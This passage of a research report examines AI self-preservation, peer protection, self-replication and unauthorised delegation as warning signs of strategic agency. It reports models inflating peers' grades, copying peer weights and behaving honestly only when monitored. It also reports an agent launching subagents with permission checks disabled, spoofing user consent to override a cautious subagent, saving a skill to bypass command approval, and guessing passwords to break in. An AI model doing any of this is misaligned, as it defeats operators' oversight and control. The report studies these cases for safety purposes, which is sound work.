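The replication tested five of the original models and confirmed that they protect peers, usually more when their history with the peer is good, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results had also changed, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer apply to the model now offered under that name.

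The most informative control replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection for the AI. A general reluctance to harm a colleague therefore fits the results better than loyalty among AI systems, which is probably not the cause. However, the comparison covers only grading, and copying a peer's weights to another server has no human equivalent.

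Clearer instructions may help less with peer-preservation than they did with shutdown. In 99% of the runs where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its reasoning included an acknowledgement that this conflicted with its instructions and a justification for doing it anyway. More reasoning made peer-preservation less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, but more common in Gemini 3 Flash.

Training can also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. The replication followed the small open model OLMo-3-7B through three stages of training after pretraining. The combined rate for four kinds of peer-preservation changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. Copying weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer who tested only for that, but behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

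The grading scenarios are probably the most relevant to delegation. An orchestrator often judges the work of its subagents, and an operator may rely on that judgement to decide which of them to stop. If the orchestrator inflates the scores, a failing subagent can keep running without anybody tampering with a shutdown control.

### Copying itself to another machine

In the peer tests, the models had a tool that could move the weights to another server. A model would have to do much more to replicate itself in the real world. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, starting the model on new machines and keeping it running there. The model receives instructions to do these tasks, so RepliBench measures ability. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues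 note that such results don't show whether a model would choose to replicate if it had ordinary alternatives and instructions not to.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task. It still struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Models have since improved so much that the result is mainly of historical interest.

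A 2025 benchmark called PropensityBench comes closer to measuring willingness. In its scenarios, some of which involve self-proliferation, models under pressure often chose dangerous tools. But the tools were simulated, so the results don't show whether the same models could have completed the tasks.

By 2026, developers could no longer argue that their models were safe only because they were incapable of serious harm. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists six ways the model might contribute to later serious harm, including copying itself out and operating independently, and running a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company. The model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, so Anthropic based its assessment on evidence that the model was unlikely to try and on safeguards that would probably catch it if it did. Anthropic judged the overall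 risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

### What developers report from use

Anthropic's reports from 2026 contain little sign of models trying to preserve themselves, but a good deal about models going too far to finish a task. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes the model as sometimes "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking first. The April report on Mythos Preview describes that model as willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but reports no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently.

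Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes planned to run scripts that launched agents with their permission checks switched off, although it was working under such checks itself. Automated monitoring of the company's own use found this in fewer than 0.001% of completions. In one case, the user had asked it to debug some calendar tools, and it tried to start an agent that could use those tools freely. A safeguard that checks commands before they run blocked the attempt.

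That rate is a share of all monitored completions, most of which presumably involved no subagents, so it doesn't measure what fraction of subagents received too much permission. If a completion is a single response from the model, a long task can contain a thousand of them, and the upper limit of one in 100,000 would still allow one such attempt in every 100 tasks of that length. The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

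Other workarounds were more common but still occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one, a subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with instructions written as if by the user, which falsely claimed that the user had composed the review. The user had typed only "post". The safeguard blocked this attempt too, but the attempt shows how an orchestrator can get around a cautious subagent by replacing it.

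When the system that approves commands stopped working, a near-final version of the model wrote a script that would run any command placed in a text file. It also saved the method as a reusable skill so that it could get around future outages. This is close to a textbook case of keeping options open, because the workaround would outlast the task and be available to any later agent that read the skill file. But its evident purpose was to get work done when the approval system failed, and Anthropic found no independent goal behind any of these cases.

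Training can teach a model to gain access even if the model has no motive to survive. During reinforcement learning, some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but gave no password, so the model earned rewards by guessing one. When Anthropic tested the released Claude models on separate tasks of this kind, every model looked for credentials in every run. In about 20% of its runs, Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways to break in. Anthropic has since excluded the faulty tasks from future training.

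A broader audit used another model to probe Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a required human approval, but less likely to explore the limits of its permissions without a task-related reason. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model is too eager to finish its work and isn't seeking control for its own sake.

The audit is least informative about delegation. The investigating model plays any other agents, and this simulation may not reproduce how real groups behave. The audit's coverage of very long runs is also limited. An incident such as the one in July would be hard to stage this way. Anthropic also acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent cases of its models reaching outside their test environments.

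## Why threat models treat these behaviours as signs of strategic agency

A threat model describes how a system could cause harm. In most threat models of catastrophic AI risk, the harm comes from an agent that understands how its own power affects its goals and acts to keep that power. Nobody can yet reliably detect this understanding inside a language model, so researchers look for behaviour it would produce, such as starting helpers nobody asked for or holding on to access. Current models do some of these things, but controlled tests suggest that they do so mostly to finish their tasks. A behaviour is therefore a useful sign of strategic agency only if it lets researchers tell whether a model is trying to keep power or just finishing its task.

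### Strategic awareness and long-term planning

"Strategic agency" has no agreed definition, and writers use even "agency" in different ways. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" for a kind of process and reserves "agent" for a system with a particular internal architecture.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives probably the most careful account of the dangerous kind of agent. It has three properties:

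- *Advanced capability*: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would achieve.

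Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Roughly, an agent has it if it can predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and uses that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans many moves ahead, but its model covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to make the business succeed.

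Carlsmith does not require a planner to maximise anything, have long-term goals or be a single program. He also allows that many systems that don't plan could together make up one that does, and that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science*, uses a different category, the *long-term planning agent*. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about agents that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than humans. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people might withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove people from the process when it gets the chance. They think long-term planners in general have the same incentive.

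The two categories overlap but are not the same. A program that scheduled a shipping fleet ten years ahead, far better than any person could, might be a long-term planning agent without knowing that anyone can switch it off. An office agent with a mediocre one-week plan to avoid replacement would have strategic awareness but not superhuman planning. Strategic agency here means making plans that take into account one's own position and power over later steps, so only the office agent has it.

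### From starting a helper to resisting correction

Writers on AI risk rarely set out in full how delegation or saved options would reveal strategic agency. A complete version of the inference would run like this:

1. Starting a helper or saving an option costs an agent something now and pays off only later.
2. An agent that does so for the sake of the later payoff needs some model of later steps.
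3. The payoff depends on whether the agent, or something acting for it, can still act when the time comes. An agent that takes this into account has a model of its own power over later steps.
4. With such a model, the agent can work out that correction or shutdown would reduce its power.
5. If its goals would be better served by keeping that power, it has a reason to resist correction.

Most of the difficulty is in telling whether a system does something for the sake of a later benefit. A squirrel that buries nuts in its first autumn has never seen a winter. Evolution favoured burying because the stored food helps later, but the squirrel doesn't need to predict that. Training can work the same way on an AI system. Moonshot AI's orchestrator earned extra reward early in training for starting subagents, so it could have learned to start them without estimating what they would achieve.

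An agent may also plan later steps using a model that leaves out the agent itself. A delivery-planning program that holds one van in reserve is keeping an option open for a good reason, but its model covers vans and roads and has no information about who controls the program.

An agent that foresees shutdown doesn't necessarily have a reason to resist it. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists other conditions that must hold. The agent's behaviour must come from its planning, which an ability to plan doesn't guarantee. It must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out, and the options it considers must include seizing power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for the power to be useful. For example, an agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many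 of these conditions.

Finally, seizing power has to look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith breaks this comparison into parts, which one could write roughly as

$$p\,(A - I) - (1-p)\,F > S$$

Here $p$ is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, $A$ is how much it values the power it would gain, and $I$ is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power. $F$ is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and $S$ is how satisfied it would be with its best legitimate option. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million. Suppose she values the money at 100, dislikes lying and stealing at 30, dreads being caught at 60, and values her present job at 20. The left side is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than 20, so she stays honest. If her chance of success were 90%,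 the left side would be 57 and she would steal the money.

A helper that keeps running after its creator stops can raise $p$ even if the creator's goals stay the same, and so make resistance more attractive. It may also be a sign of resistance. An operator therefore has some reason to worry about an unauthorised helper even if the agent started it from habit.

### Helpers that nobody monitors

The best-known argument about such helpers comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Suppose an agent repairs software, and a test server writes a 1 to a file whenever a repair works. The agent could conclude that its reward comes from working software or from the 1 in the file. Everything it has seen fits both explanations, and no observation can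 refute the second. It could find out more by writing a 1 to the file itself. If that also brings reward, the best long-term plan is to take control of the file and stop anyone from correcting it.

Cohen's later essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion. They are that a sufficiently advanced agent would think up hypotheses at least as well as a person, would understand when information is worth the effort of getting it, would have no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis about the file, and could test that hypothesis with little effort. If theory can't rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions could probably manage it. And an advanced agent could usually beat a weaker one, such as a human operator, in any winnable contest. Cohen accepts that these assumptions won't hold for some agents.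 For example, an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would probably believe that the world is a chess board, because that hypothesis is much simpler than one in which a computer on Earth simulates chess.

Cohen discusses helpers when considering an off switch. Designers can build an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the switch, so it doesn't try to prevent this. But the agent would still have to hide any plan to take over its reward until people were powerless to stop it. Suppose the plan includes starting a second agent, a helper that gathers power and secures the first agent's reward. Once the helper is running, switching off the first agent achieves nothing, because the helper will keep defending the first agent's reward channel even though that agent's computer may be off.

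The plan might not include anything people would call a helper. Cohen argues more generally that a plan would have an unnecessary weakness if it collapsed without further input from the agent that made it. An agent could leave behind systems that respond to its messages, but it would have no reason to make them stop working when the messages stop. This supports the case for credentials that expire unless an operator renews them, since they impose a dependence on continued input that the agent would leave out.

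The argument assumes that the agent is trying to get reward, which Turner's essay on reward gives reasons to doubt. Cohen replies to similar critics with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out during play what produces reward and then do more of it, which Cohen considers the same as trying to get reward. This seems right for agents that learn from a reward signal as they work, but it is less convincing for most language-model agents, which receive no rewards while they work.

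An agent with a short enough horizon has no incentive to set up outside helpers. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe an agent that maximizes only its reward in the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Any helper it arranged outside would start work after the last reward, so the agent would gain nothing. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less. But the design would take far too much computation to run, and the safety result depends on an assumption about how the agent models the world. Today's agents have internet access and often work for days, so they lack both the isolation and the short horizon that the design relies on.

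Estimates of the danger vary widely with the form of the argument. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, by multiplying the probabilities of six claims that all have to be true, and later raised it to more than 10%. Cohen instead added up generous estimates for every route to survival, which came to 61%, and counted the other 39% as catastrophe. Cohen also set no date for the catastrophe and assumed that somebody will build human-level AI by 2070. Both estimates are personal judgements, and they differ too much to show how much weight a warning sign deserves.

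### Warning signs in company and official documents

Developers use a narrower set of signs. Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The abilities these companies test for include autonomous replication and automated AI research. A model that can copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running has an obvious way to increase what it can do later, whatever its goals.

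Two of the six risk pathways in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview involve later models. The model might leave security holes in code for its successors to find, or corrupt the data on which Anthropic trains them. Either would extend the model's influence through agents that don't exist yet. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to corrupt training data, partly because it would need to produce more corrupted data than fits in one transcript, and so keep up the effort across many separate runs.

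The report also says that training a model to plan far ahead might, in theory, lead it to seek power in general, even if every outcome it earned reward for was harmless. Anthropic therefore screened its training tasks for whether they rewarded the model for pursuing goals far beyond the task itself, and whether power, resources or influence would help it earn the reward. No task scored highly on both. This is a sensible check, though it could miss a tendency that arose from many tasks that each looked harmless.

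But Anthropic doesn't infer a strategic motive from these actions. If the model copied itself outside the company, Anthropic thinks it would most likely be as an extreme workaround on a long, difficult task. The model might also start an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company to get past a permission check or usage limit. The threat model covers harmful actions whether or not the model intends to increase risk. This is the right choice for preventing harm, because a copy started to meet a deadline may be as hard to find as any other.

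*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet some of their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must also consider a model's tendencies and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, as well as its capabilities. A harness that lets a model start subagents would seem to give it one such affordance. The code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but developers must still comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to begin enforcing in August 2026.

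METR's example of a company framework, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), follows the code and lists possible sources of loss of control, including self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to changes in goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The last item presumably refers to something more like training a new model, but its wording could also cover any orchestrator that starts a subagent with new instructions. A compliance officer who read it that way would have to report routine work at many software companies.

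Lawmakers have also taken up the broader idea of loss of control. Pistillo (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes that California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the EU code all include duties to assess and reduce loss-of-control threats. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control, like unreliability, as a risk from malfunctions. It reports progress in autonomous operation but makes no policy recommendations. It also finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

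### Regulating planning or autonomy

The most drastic proposal is in the Science article, where Cohen and colleagues call on governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, to control the resources needed to build them, and to require reporting. They propose a ban because they don't think tests would reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre at Berkeley where Cohen worked, explains that to find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity is dangerous, and a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well.

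A ban needs a way to decide which agents it covers. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that the only specific criterion the Science article suggests is the computing power used in training. The EU uses a similar measure, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. Yet this 2024 model can do much less than the agents of late 2026. Osogami objects that agents now gain much of their ability from computation while they work, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

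Osogami proposes limiting how long an agent may act on its own. In the simplest version, if experience shows that any sequence of 99 actions carries very low risk, then a sequence of 100 is probably safe enough to allow. Once people have experience with 100, they can consider 101. This rule is more practical than the impact penalties discussed earlier because it requires only a record of the agent's actions, not a description of the state of the world.

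Delegation makes the actions hard to count. Kimi K2.6's largest swarm can take 4,000 steps with 300 subagents, or about 13 steps each. Under a limit of 100 steps, it would pass if a regulator counted each agent separately, but the whole run would be 40 times the limit. Counting agents separately would encourage developers to split long plans into short pieces, while counting the whole run would treat 300 harmless lookups like one long unsupervised plan. Counting critical steps, the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence, would measure planning better but ignore the risk that grows with the number of agents. Osogami raises this risk when discussing computation, because having many agents attempt a task makes it more likely that one will exploit a loophole. If each of 300 independent agents had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 95%.

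Short runs may also provide little evidence about longer ones. Osogami mentions an agent that behaves well until a chosen date, and such an agent could pass every stage before then.

A less restrictive approach is to make delegation visible. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* argues for ways to monitor agents and their subagents, and describes a proposal by Chan, Kolt and others to give each running agent an ID. These IDs would help an operator reconstruct which agent started which. They would not show why an agent delegated, or trace delegation through unsigned instructions left in a shared folder, but they would place little burden on legitimate users.

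### Ordinary delegation as a false alarm

A coding product that starts ten subagents for every request does so because its maker designed it that way. Many traditional chess programs give a position extra points for mobility, the number of moves available to their pieces, so they keep their options open in nearly every game. Such a program would score well on empowerment, but it has no representation of an operator or an off switch.

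Bayes' rule shows how little such behaviour reveals. If $H$ is the hypothesis that an agent is strategic and $B$ is the observed behaviour, then

$$P(H \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(B \mid H)\,P(H) + P(B \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is strategic. If strategic agents start subagents in 90% of long tasks and other agents do so in 80%, seeing a subagent raises that probability only to 5.6%. Delegation is weak evidence because nearly every agent with the right harness does it. An unauthorised helper still running after the task would be much stronger evidence if strategic agents left one in 20% of their tasks and other agents did so in 0.5%. Finding one would then raise the probability from 5% to 68%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the conclusion depends mainly on the ratio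 between the rate for strategic agents and the rate for others.

### Strategic agents that would show no sign

On the same figures, the absence of a specific sign gives little reassurance. If the operator finds no unauthorised helper, the probability that the agent is strategic falls only from 5% to about 4%, because four in five strategic agents wouldn't have left one on that task.

An agent that already has a large budget and all the access it needs can plan far ahead without starting a subagent or collecting another password. Carlsmith's definition also allows for a planner that can only answer questions. Such a planner could influence later events through its advice, and a monitor that counted processes and passwords would not detect it.

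An AI may also avoid creating helpers because it understands the risk. Salib's argument implies that an AI with a clear view of its own interests would hesitate to create a capable agent it couldn't control. On this view, an agent that starts successors carelessly shows less strategic awareness than one that refuses. A threat model that treats creating helpers as a sign of strategic agency would then underrate some of the agents that matter most.

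A group can lack a single planner, and nobody has identified one in the July incident. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, and he notes that specialised systems might show planning or strategic awareness only in combination. People can also supply the planning or strategic awareness that an AI system lacks. If a criminal provides the strategy and an AI system does the hacking, someone who examines only the AI system might find no strategic agency.

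### Questions an operator can check

Four questions about observed behaviour would do better than a simple search for helpers or saved options.

Operators can usually check whether somebody authorised the delegation by looking at the harness's settings and the instructions, which removes most false alarms. Unauthorised delegation is a reason to act, but it doesn't establish a motive, because models take forbidden shortcuts to finish ordinary work and their instructions are often vague.

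Another useful question is whether the new options exceed what the task needs. If an agent must read one folder, a password for that folder is enough. An administrator's password for the whole company gives it far more access than it needs, though the agent may have taken that password only because it found it first. Choosing the broader of two passwords that would have worked equally well is stronger evidence of strategic agency than using the only one available.

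Options are also stronger evidence of strategic agency when they outlast the task. A nightly script or a saved method for avoiding approval gives the AI system that created it more power later, whereas a subagent that stops when it returns its report does not. Some lasting options are legitimate, such as handover notes, so the evidence is strongest when the operator neither requested the option nor knew about it.

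The last question is whether the behaviour changes when the options stop being useful. This takes an experiment, because it asks what the agent would have done under different conditions. Suppose researchers leave an administrator's password where an agent will come across it, and run three versions of the same job. In one, the agent needs the password for the job. In another, the job doesn't need it, but a later session could use it. In the third, the password expires before anybody could use it. The agent's choices would then separate three explanations that look identical when the password is simply useful:

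| What drives the agent | Saves a password it needs now | Saves one useful only later | Saves one that will expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Yes | No | No |
| Power over later steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column distinguishes strategic agency from diligence, and the right-hand column distinguishes it from habit. In a similar test by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help with their task. This is evidence against both habit and a general preference for having more options, at least in short jobs.

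Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because an agent might save the password expecting its operator to want it. That is planning for later but hardly sinister, so researchers must also consider whether the agent was authorised to save it. The agent must also believe what the researchers tell it about the password, and a model that suspects a test may leave the password alone. If an agent saves a password that is useless for now once in a thousand runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

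When agents work as a group, operators need to ask these questions about everything the agents share as well as about each agent. In July, OpenAI's agents left behind material that other agents later used to regain administrator access. A check of each earlier agent at the end of its run could have found nothing still running, even though other agents could still use the material to regain access.
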